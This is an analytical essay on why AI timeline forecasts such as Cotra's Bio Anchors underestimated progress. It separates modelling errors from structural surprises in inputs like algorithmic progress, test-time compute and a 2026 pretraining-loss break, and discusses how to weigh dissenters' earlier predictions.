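In a survey run by AI Digest, 421 people forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of 2024 the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4x, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore explains about two-fifths of the shortfall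 in dollars, and unexpectedly fast growth (about 4.8x) explains the rest.

Alexander uses the same method to diagnose Bio Anchors, a harder case. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compares data collected by Epoch AI with a model Tom Davidson published in 2023. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that Davidson's model builds on Bio Anchors by adding feedback, in which AI that can do part of the work of AI research speeds up further progress.

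*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the expected growth in effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency) as 3.6x a year and the realised growth as 10.7x. For algorithmic progress alone, the figures are 1.3x and 3.0x. Over five years:

- Effective compute should have grown 3.6^5, or about 600-fold. It grew 10.7^5, or about 140,000-fold. The shortfall is a factor of 232, which is 2.37 orders of magnitude.
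- Algorithms should have improved 1.3^5, or 3.7-fold. They improved 3.0^5, or 243-fold. That shortfall is a factor of 65, or 1.82 orders of magnitude.
- Algorithmic progress therefore accounts for 1.82 / 2.37, or 77%, of the gap.

At the expected rate, the progress of those five years would have taken a little over nine. The remaining 23% of the gap comes from physical computation, which grew 3.6x a year instead of the 2.8x that these figures imply. (That 3.6x is the same number as the expected growth in effective compute, but it measures something else.)

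The post *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* matches Alexander's description of the report card but has different totals. It puts expected growth in effective compute at about 2.5x a year and realised growth at about 12x, a gap of 3.4 orders of magnitude over five years. If the two rates for algorithms stay the same, algorithms account for only 53% of that gap. The lower expectation seems the better figure for Davidson's model, because it follows from his starting assumptions. He assumed that the share of world output spent on computing would grow by 19% a year, the fraction of it used for training by about 55%, and world output by 3%. These multiply to 1.9x a year for physical computation, and multiplying by the expected 1.3x for algorithms gives about 2.5x.

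Neither comparison quite fits Cotra's own forecast. She assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, at a price that works out to about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP. This is about 4,000 times the 10^23 that Alexander gives for GPT-3 in 2020, and implies growth of about 5.3x a year, faster than the 3.6x in his table. On these numbers, she did not underestimate physical computation before 2025, so algorithmic progress explains the whole shortfall. After 2025, she assumed much slower growth in computation, about 1.9x a year. Algorithmic progress is the largest single source of error in all three comparisons, accounting for about half to all of the gap, depending on the model and the years.

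### The date with corrected inputs

Alexander reports that with Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence. This makes the correction sound simpler than it was. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* made two changes to the model, whose original date for full automation of the economy was about 2040:

| Change | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Faster growth in computation and algorithms | Late 2034 |
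| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The headline date of "around 2030" is an average over scenarios, some of which assume that growth slows. Correcting only the growth rates, the part based on Epoch AI's data, moves the model only about halfway to that date.

The second change lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. Nobody has observed this requirement, because nobody has built the system. The post estimated that companies could use AI systems of late 2024 to automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that those systems had taken around 10^27 effective FLOP to train. It then used Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six more orders of magnitude of effective FLOP. According to the post, the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, and using 0.25% or 15% instead would change the result substantially. The change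 therefore replaces one estimate with a later one, which may well be better but can't show that the first was wrong in the way a measured growth rate can.

The order of the substitutions also affects how many years each one moves the date. Rounded to whole years, the shift from faster growth is five years if the reviewer substitutes it first and three if second. The shift from the lower requirement is eight years if first and six if second. Averaging the two orders assigns four of the eleven years to growth and seven to the requirement. Shares measured in orders of magnitude don't depend on the order, because effective compute is a product and the logarithms of its factors add up.

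This gives some support to the rival diagnosis in *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, which argues that estimating the computation needed for AGI is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander replies, in effect, that the strange anchors hardly mattered, since keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the model's dates. But that anchor is near the average of the others, so dropping them could hardly have changed the result. The test doesn't show what would happen if the true requirement were thousands of times lower. In Davidson's model, a change of that size moves the date more than all the corrections to growth do.

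Substitution can also only trace a miss to inputs that the model has. Cotra and Davidson left out the growing length of training runs, and Cotra's model has no input for test-time compute. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* points out that GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If test-time compute compensated for the smaller increase, a reviewer using Cotra's model might attribute its effect to better algorithms or a lower requirement, because the model has inputs for those.

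A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed the conclusion of Bio Anchors in advance. If so, a higher figure for algorithmic progress would have been offset by adjustments elsewhere, and the date would have stayed in the 2050s. Alexander answered that only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, which left Cotra little freedom over that input, and that the other inputs were more or less correct. The commenter replied that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her timelines through about five changes, none of them a straightforward increase in algorithmic progress, so there was room to adjust. That is fair, but it isn't evidence that anyone used that room to protect a conclusion. Substitution can identify which input in the finished model caused the miss, but it can't establish what Cotra would have published if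 that input had been different.

### An input with no range

Coverage cannot be calculated for the input that mattered most, because Cotra entered it as a fixed number, which Hobbhahn criticised in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. A fixed number has no range for the true value to fall outside, so the input cannot strictly count as a miss. Taken literally, a fixed number gives every other value a probability of zero, so it would earn an infinitely bad log score if the true value differed at all, which would be unfair.

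A reviewer can ask instead what range would have been reasonable. The studies Cotra cited, as she summarised them, suggested that the computation needed for a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months, an improvement of 1.3x to 1.9x a year. A range covering all of that evidence would still have missed 3.0x a year, which means doubling in under eight months. Even Hobbhahn, who thought Cotra's estimate was too slow, had a best guess of 1.3 to 1.6 years per doubling, or 1.5x to 1.7x a year, and his aggressive scenario reached 2x at most.

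Hobbhahn's best guess moved the median date from about 2052 to about 2036, and his aggressive scenario moved it to about 2032. But he changed several inputs at once, including the weights on the anchors and the computation a model would need compared with a human brain, so we can't tell from either date what effect faster algorithmic progress has by itself.

### The realised value is an estimate too

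The computation used in a training run is fairly easy to count. Measuring algorithmic progress is harder because it requires deciding which models are equally capable and comparing how much computation each took to train, and people who do this get very different answers.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* uses 1.5x a year in its conservative scenario, in response to critics who think Epoch AI's method overstates progress. It also raises the possibility that new training techniques have pushed the rate to 10x or more. At the high end, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the computation needed to match an existing capability falls by about 60x a year. Shah objected that a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result, because their developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. The reply was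 that groups of models without those models still showed declines equivalent to 16x to 26x a year.

The table shows how the verdict changes when only the realised rate for algorithms changes. It keeps the shortfall in physical computation from Alexander's figures (0.55 orders of magnitude over five years).

| Realised algorithmic progress | Five-year shortfall from algorithms | Share of the total gap |
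|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 0.3 orders of magnitude | 36% |
| 3.0x | 1.8 | 77% |
| 16x | 5.5 | 91% |
| 60x | 8.3 | 94% |

Algorithmic progress caused more than half of the gap if its true rate was above about 1.7x a year. If the rate was 1.5x, Cotra's estimate was nearly right and something else was the main cause.

The very high figures are probably the wrong comparison for Bio Anchors. Once one company has reached a capability, others can reach it more cheaply by copying its methods or training on its model's outputs. Cotra's input is the falling cost of training a system that nobody has built yet, so there is nothing to copy.

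Adding up individual improvements tends to give lower estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a gain of perhaps 3x to "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Drawing on work by Gundlach and colleagues, it finds that five smaller refinements contributed less than 1.5x in total. These gains accumulated over several years, so they fall well short of 3x a year, although the post also counts other kinds of improvement. One disputed item is how efficiently software uses the chips. One estimate puts this gain at up to 20x, but *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out that the fraction of peak chip performance that large training runs achieve has varied by less than a factor of two over six years.

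Compounding algorithmic gains may itself be a mistake. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, compares algorithmic progress to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. The farm does not end up with a thousand times as much fruit. He thinks most algorithmic gains likewise apply only to the systems of their time and stop mattering a few years later. If only half of the five-year gain, measured in orders of magnitude, carried over, the 243-fold improvement would shrink to about 16-fold and the algorithms' share of the gap would fall from 77% to 53%.

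Cotra's figure was therefore probably too low, since this holds for all but the lowest estimates in the range. It is less certain that this one input caused most of the error.

### Forecasts that came closer

The survey that underestimated AI revenue did much better on technical benchmarks. Respondents made their forecasts around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI compared the medians with the best scores a year later:

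| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Another median forecast, for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, was within a point of the result. The largest miss was on Cybench, at 20 points. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and suggested two causes. Some respondents had reasoned from how hard the problems seemed instead of extrapolating existing trends. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because evidence of hacking ability would attract scrutiny. A better forecast of AI ability wouldn't have corrected this second mistake, which was about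 what companies would disclose.

Even these results are uncertain. Epoch AI's review first gave the OSWorld figure as 66.3%, which would have made the median forecast about 6 points too low instead of nearly 13. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks, and it comes from Gemini 3 Pro, so a stronger model might have scored higher.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. The median forecasts were on the right side of 50% in two of the three cases, but their total log score was −3.1 bits, slightly worse than the −3 bits from answering 50% every time.

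Cotra came third out of the 421. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Her result suggests that the failure of Bio Anchors had little to do with a general lack of forecasting skill, though errors in an assumed growth rate also have far less time to compound in a one-year forecast. Assuming growth of 1.3x a year when the true rate is 3.0x makes a forecast wrong by a factor of 2.3 after one year and about 4,000 after ten.

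## Telling a modeling error from a structural surprise

Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was probably too low. To judge whether she could have known that, a reviewer can try to carefully redo the estimate using only the data and methods that existed on the forecast date, with a range as wide as that evidence justifies. If the range covers what later happened, the miss was a modeling error. Otherwise, either algorithmic progress itself changed after the forecast or people were already measuring it badly.

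Applying today's better method to data from before the forecast shows whether the process changed or was measured badly. If the method gives the old rate for the old period and a faster rate afterwards, the process changed, which a structural surprise requires. If it gives the faster rate for the old period too, the process was already fast. A forecaster may be blameless for relying on a bad measurement, but the remedy in that case is better measurement.

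"With care" needs a limit, because a large team working for years could have found almost anything in the 2020 literature. A fair re-estimate assumes only the effort that a competent forecaster would give to an input of that importance.

### Shocks, wrong assumptions and breaks

In *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry trace forecast errors to sources including shocks after the forecast date, badly specified models, inaccurate starting data and changes in the economy itself. They emphasize structural breaks that shift a long-run average, such as the normal rate of growth, most. A flawed model of a stable economy tends to make errors about as large as its past errors, so its users know roughly what to expect. After the average shifts, many models keep predicting a return to the old one and repeatedly miss in the same direction.

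The three main causes leave different patterns. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a quantity will grow at a constant rate, and measures the errors in its logarithm:

| What went wrong | Error after t years | Error on data from before the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A shock: one jump of size s | s | None |
| A wrong assumption: the growth rate is too low by d a year | d × t | d for each year |
| A break: growth speeds up by d a year, b years after the forecast | d × (t − b) once t exceeds b | None |

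A wrong assumption and an early structural break look much the same afterwards, and you can tell them apart only by checking the older data. Telling a break from a shock requires waiting, because the two look alike at first.

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended a similar routine in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), a review he wrote after the Bank had greatly underestimated inflation. He advised staff to report significant forecast errors and their sources, especially errors that remain after accounting for surprises in the usual outside assumptions, such as energy prices. Policymakers should then regularly discuss whether structural change, a misspecified model or faulty judgment calls for a different approach. AI forecasters can use the same routine, but they have far less data. An economist may have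 two hundred quarters of inflation figures, while the main study behind Cotra's estimate had six data points.

### What was available, and to whom

The re-estimation test depends on what counts as available evidence, which is useful to grade on four levels. The case for a modeling error is strongest when the evidence was public and somebody had already used it, as with the chip prices that some XPT participants overlooked.

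Other evidence is public but unused because nobody has put together the figures from different published papers. If that evidence would have exposed the error, the miss was still foreseeable, but the forecaster deserves less blame because assembling the figures might have taken months.

Some evidence is private. OpenAI's measurements of how well its base models predict text were private until November 2026, so the company's staff could have foreseen a change in them that surprised everyone else. Other evidence doesn't exist because nobody has run the experiment. A forecaster can't be at fault for not using it, but may be at fault for giving a range that was too narrow given how much was unknown.

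Evidence is easy to pick out once the event has shown which pieces mattered, so finding it in the record doesn't settle how much it was worth at the time. Roberta Wohlstetter made this point in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. American codebreakers had intercepted a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. After the attack this looked like an obvious warning, but Tokyo had also been asking about ships in other ports, and plenty of other intelligence had pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union.

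A reviewer who finds an early sign of a change in trend should also look for similar signs that no lasting change followed. If forty published results looked equally striking and two of them marked a lasting change, then any one of them justified a probability of about 5% that the trend would change, however well it fits what happened later.

### Algorithmic progress, as it looked in 2020

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. According to her description, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, they took six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. The six results fit a halving of the required computation about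 every 16 months, or a 1.7x improvement a year. Hernandez and Brown also cited software for solving mixed integer programs, a type of optimisation problem. Its solving time on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months for 21 years.

Cotra's other source was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She chose not to examine it in detail because Grace had written it largely before the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into the measure Cotra needed. Cotra relied instead on someone who knew the results and thought them consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

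Cotra then assumed slower progress than these sources suggested, with the compute needed to train a transformative model halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Halving the compute for such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main input.

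Her central estimate is fairly defensible. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time gives a 13-fold improvement over five years, compared with about 4-fold on her assumption and about 240-fold at the realised rate. Using their rate unchanged would still have underestimated the improvement by a factor of 18. In orders of magnitude, her adjustment accounts for just under a third of the shortfall, and the published rate she started from accounts for the rest.

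The adjustment is easier to criticise. Both of her reasons pointed towards slower progress, but there was at least one reason to expect faster progress. ImageNet supplies a fixed set of training images, so a study based on it can hardly measure the gains from collecting better data. Anyone could have noticed that in 2020, although nobody then knew how much it mattered for language models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, later combined model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7.

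Alexander explains the low figure differently. He points to later research in which the apparent speed of progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. He may well be right, but the research came later, so it can't count against a forecast made in 2020.

Most of the evidence suggests that algorithmic progress was already faster than people thought before 2020, rather than speeding up afterwards. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) applied a different statistical method to ImageNet results going back to 2012 and estimated a halving every nine months. Its 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months includes both the realised rate for the 2020s, a halving in under eight months, and Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated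 a halving about every eight months, using language models published between 2012 and 2023. Both studies cover years before Cotra's forecast, and neither study's faster estimate depends on progress having sped up in 2020.

Patel and Han's figures support the same conclusion. They found that the gains from data and models were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years. That means the compute needed halved roughly every 13 months, close to the pace Hernandez and Brown found for the 2010s. Patel and Han trained only small models, using at most 10^19 FLOP each. At that scale, progress in the efficiency of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) apparently did not speed up much after 2020.

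Small experiments may miss a large part of algorithmic progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large models much more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a new design reduces the compute needed by 1.1x for a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4x for one of 10^25. A study that measures how little compute researchers need to match a system from 2012 would miss most of a gain like that.

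The error in the central estimate looks more like a measurement problem than a structural surprise. Some of the evidence that could have corrected it was public but unused, since most of the image-recognition results that Erdil and Besiroglu analysed were in print by 2020. It would be harsh to expect Cotra to have done their study herself for one input among four. Even if she had, she couldn't have ruled out 16 months, because the method's interval ran from 4 to 25 months.

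Cotra's summary range of 13 to 36 months is too narrow to include two much faster gains that Hernandez and Brown report outside image recognition. In translation, a newer type of model surpassed an older one three years later with 61 times less computation, which means the computation needed halved about every six months. In Go, AlphaZero matched its predecessor after one year with an eighth of the computation, a halving every four months.

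Wohlstetter's warning applies here, because a reviewer who knows the outcome would pick out these figures. Comparisons over a short period around a breakthrough also exaggerate the lasting rate, so they were a poor reason to move the central estimate, but a good reason to extend the range to six months, which would have covered the outcome. This evidence was public and appeared in the main paper she relied on.

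Cotra knew the estimate was weak. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the opposite direction, but her headline calculation used a single growth rate. Alexander's defence is that only one usable study existed at the time. This helps excuse the central estimate but makes the missing range harder to excuse. Alexander also suggests that if Cotra had used distributions for the growth rates, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified them as crucial and left more room for early dates. The lack of a range should therefore be judged a modeling error.

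### Reasoning models and test-time compute

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on several measures sped up around then. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. The score rose fairly steadily both before and after that change.

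The cause is harder to identify because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out, developers started using more computation to produce answers, relying more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and having models write out their reasoning, all within a few months. One of the paper's four measures, based on coding tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

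According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which had a similar break only in late 2025. That fits a new technique spreading from one company to another better than it fits an acceleration of the whole field.

Alexander thinks this kink is too small to explain Cotra's error, but according to the LessWrong reply to his essay, it changed how progress scales. Much of their disagreement depends on whether the change was a single jump or a lasting increase in speed. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, argues that reinforcement learning may have been catching up with the scale of pretraining, which would bring the longer trend forward by less than a year in total. Alexander would then be right to call the change minor, since Bio Anchors seems to be about twenty years too late. But if progress permanently doubled in speed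 in 2024, the field would be ten years ahead of the old trend by 2034. The data so far can't rule out either possibility.

Whichever it was, a forecaster in 2020 could have known the principle, which was public and in use for games. DeepMind reported in 2017 that its Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves before playing, and only 3,055 when its network chose moves directly. But there was no evidence then that language models would benefit in a similar way, let alone by how much or when, so nobody could have derived a 2024 speed-up from Go ratings.

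A careful modeler might still have noticed that the model had no input for computation used after training, in a field where such computation already made a large difference. Cotra distinguished steady algorithmic progress from "breakthrough" progress, but she defined a breakthrough as an advance that makes an otherwise impossible system feasible. The date and size of the 2024 change were a structural surprise, but leaving no room for any change of that type was a debatable modeling choice.

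### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining

A newer case is still open. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

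*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) covers 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a breakpoint in February 2026. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the breakpoint and about 17% a year after it.

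This is a very clear break on a chart, but the measurement may be partly responsible. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artifact, though the post itself doubts this, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. It also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later rate look more exceptional, but it could not have produced a bend in 2026 on its own.

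Another possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The published losses fit this quite well, since they improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the slow years and the fast months should be averaged together. From late 2022 to November 2026, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate and a third of the new one.

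The third explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which would change the process itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They call this "very unexpected", although they had expected powerful AI sooner than most forecasters did. nostalgebraist suspects that the speed-up at Anthropic is just the reasoning-model break arriving late.

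Other measures complicate all three explanations. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 2026 research note in which METR tries to explain why OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend while the ECI and another capability index do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output. The pretraining break may therefore be real but not extend to what the finished systems can do.

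More data could settle much of this. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Figures from other companies would also help, because gw's explanation is specific to OpenAI and would not account for a similar bend elsewhere at the same time. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has published that company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so the comparison can begin. The next year of results may be the best test, because loss should fall more slowly once a backlog of research runs out, but should keep falling fast if AI is speeding up research.

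The same missed forecast can be a modeling error for one forecaster and a structural surprise for another, depending on what each could have known. For example, suppose a forecaster predicted in January 2026 that OpenAI's loss would keep falling at the old rate. An outsider would hardly have been negligent to predict this, because the loss figures were private. Outsiders could have known that OpenAI was struggling with pretraining, and so that a recovery was possible, but not how large it would be. An OpenAI researcher who had the loss curve and knew about the unused improvements would have had much less excuse.

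### Allowing for breaks nobody can name

A range should leave more room for an unnamed break if breaks happen often. Alexander counts two breaks in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and the one in 2024. The rate they imply depends on the period chosen. If breaks arrive at random, two in the 15 years since 2010 imply a 74% chance of at least one in the next decade, while two in the 70 years since the field began imply 25%. The shorter period exaggerates the rate because it begins with a break, and the longer one includes decades in which little about AI was measurable. Even 25% is too high to leave out of a ten-year forecast.

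The usual objection is that ranges wide enough to include such breaks are useless. If a forecaster in 2020 expected the computation needed for a task to halve every 13 to 19 months, the implied improvement over a decade would be between 80-fold and 600-fold. If the forecaster instead used a central estimate of 16 months and allowed for a break that made progress twice as fast or half as fast from the start, the range would be 13-fold to 33,000-fold.

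A very wide forecast range would be useless for some purposes. A central bank, for example, can't set interest rates with a forecast that inflation will be between −5% and 15%. Bernanke's review recommended that the Bank of England replace its fan charts, which showed ranges around the central forecast, with alternative scenarios. A scenario lets the forecaster describe a specific structural break and its consequences without greatly widening the usual forecast range.

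The objection is much weaker for Bio Anchors. Cotra's medians for the training requirement already spanned thirteen orders of magnitude, and people still found the resulting dates useful. Adding about three more orders of magnitude for algorithmic progress would have raised the probability of early and late dates, but the forecast would still have been useful.

A forecaster can also keep a narrow main range and set aside some probability for a break. Reserving 10% lowers the log score by only 0.15 bits when no break comes. If a break does come, and the reserve raises the probability given to the actual outcome from 0.1% to 2%, the score improves by 4.3 bits. With these numbers, the reserve improves the average score if breaks affect more than about one forecast in thirty. By that standard, forecasters in 2020 had reason to make some allowance even if breaks are much rarer than Alexander's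 two kinks suggest.

Cotra's more recent forecasts do include ranges. In January 2026 she predicted the length of software task that the best AI system would complete about half the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best system could then manage tasks of about five hours, and that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because the trend might recently have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Reaching 40 hours would require doubling every four months, so she gave some weight to a much faster trend.

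By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. But that measurement had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range she had forecast for December. She had also given a result above 40 hours a one-in-five chance. Such a result would be a reason to raise the next median, but weak evidence that her forecast range was too narrow.

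## Who disagreed at the time

A reviewer who re-estimates an input from old data already knows the outcome, unlike people who made forecasts at the time. If some of those people had the same public information as the forecaster and gave the eventual outcome a real chance, it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

### What a dissenter can show

Suppose a reviewer is unsure whether the evidence available at the time supported a 40% chance of some event or only a 5% chance. The reviewer picks one well-informed person before looking at any records, then finds that this person had publicly given the event at least a 30% chance. If half of all well-informed people would have gone that high on evidence supporting 40%, and one in fifty on evidence supporting 5%, the finding favours 40% over 5% by 25 to 1.

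If the reviewer instead searches 200 people's forecasts for any of 30% or more, they learn almost nothing from finding one. Even if the evidence supported only 5%, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 went that high. The share of people who went that high is more informative, because it would be about 100 of the 200 in the first case and about four in the second. A reviewer who cites a dissenter should therefore also report how many people they checked.

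A dissenter may have known something that other people didn't. If an OpenAI researcher with access to unpublished results expected a jump in progress, their forecast helps show that the jump was foreseeable at OpenAI, but not that Cotra or the XPT participants should have foreseen it.

A lack of dissent is weak evidence that a miss was unforeseeable. People often don't write their expectations down, or have reasons to keep them private, and a whole field can rely on the same misleading study. Algorithmic progress may be an example. Hobbhahn was one of the few critics of Bio Anchors to estimate its rate, and even his aggressive scenario was slower than the progress that followed. Perhaps the evidence didn't support a faster rate, or Hobbhahn and Cotra were relying on the same few papers.

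### What counts as having said so

After the financial crisis of 2008, prominent bankers and officials said that almost nobody had seen it coming. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, looked for economists and commentators who had, and credited only those who met four criteria:

- They gave some account of how they had reached their conclusion.
- They predicted more than a fall in house prices. They also expected a recession to follow, and explained the link.
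- They made the prediction themselves, in public. Another person's word for it was not enough.
- They attached some timing to it.

Twelve people passed. Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago had warned in 2005 that perverse incentives in deregulated financial markets were putting the economy at risk, but he failed because he did not indicate when trouble might come. Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements failed for the same reason. John Talbott, a former investment banker, failed because he had described the housing bubble accurately but only hinted at its wider consequences.

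The timing criterion is loose. A 2001 statement that Bezemer credits to the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer placed the collapse of the housing bubble "in the foreseeable future", which would have fit a collapse in 2003 or 2011 equally well. Dean Baker, a Washington economist, took a much bigger risk by forecasting in November 2006 that the American economy would shrink by 0.7% in 2007. It grew by 2%, and the recession officially began that December. Both men meet the criteria, which don't distinguish between them. The criteria don't require a probability either, so someone who thought a crash was certain gets the same credit as someone who thought it merely likely.

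Bezemer published in June 2009, before all the outcomes were known. He credited Stephen Keen, who had written in December 2006 that Australia was heading for a recession and might already be in one. The evidence that Keen was right was a set of official forecasts that the Australian economy would shrink in 2009, but Australia then avoided a recession. Anyone who credits the critics of Bio Anchors today is in a similar position, because transformative AI has not arrived and the arrival date that would prove them right is still a forecast.

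The second criterion is perhaps the most useful one for AI, because it requires the dissenter to have predicted the thing now in dispute. Someone who in 2020 expected language models to improve quickly did not necessarily predict transformative AI by 2035, and a critic who said that Cotra's date was too late did not necessarily notice that her figure for algorithmic progress was too low.

Records of dissent also differ in how much they pin down. In rough order of strength:

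| Kind of record | What it establishes | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dated probability | Direction, size and timing | The person may have given it little thought | Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16% for Olympiad gold by 2025 |
| A bet | A limit on the probability | The stakes may be trivial | Yudkowsky's 2017 bet on human extinction by 2030 |
| The tail of a survey distribution | That a group did not rule the outcome out | Careless answers can produce it | The XPT experts' 8.6% for Olympiad gold |
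| A critique without numbers | Direction | A very wide range of outcomes would confirm it | Yudkowsky's 2021 attack on Bio Anchors |
| A later recollection | That the idea may have been around | Memory shifts towards the outcome | Accounts of private talks in 2018 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

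A bet shows that the person cared enough to risk something, but it reveals only a bound. Someone who stands to lose L or win W, and cares only about the money, should accept if

p ≥ L / (L + W)

where p is their probability of winning. At even odds that means at least 50%, and they might believe 51% or 99%. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Taken at face value, this puts his median before 2030, but he said at the time that the bet wasn't very serious.

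Critiques without numbers cause the most argument, and the main case is Yudkowsky's critique of Bio Anchors. He later summarised it as saying roughly that neither he nor Cotra knew the date, that her premises were false, and that, if she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, her timelines were too long. He made the critique publicly and gave reasons, and he correctly predicted the direction in which Cotra later revised her view. The critique fails Bezemer's standard on timing, as Rajan's warning did, because it is as consistent with a date of 2049 as with one of 2025.

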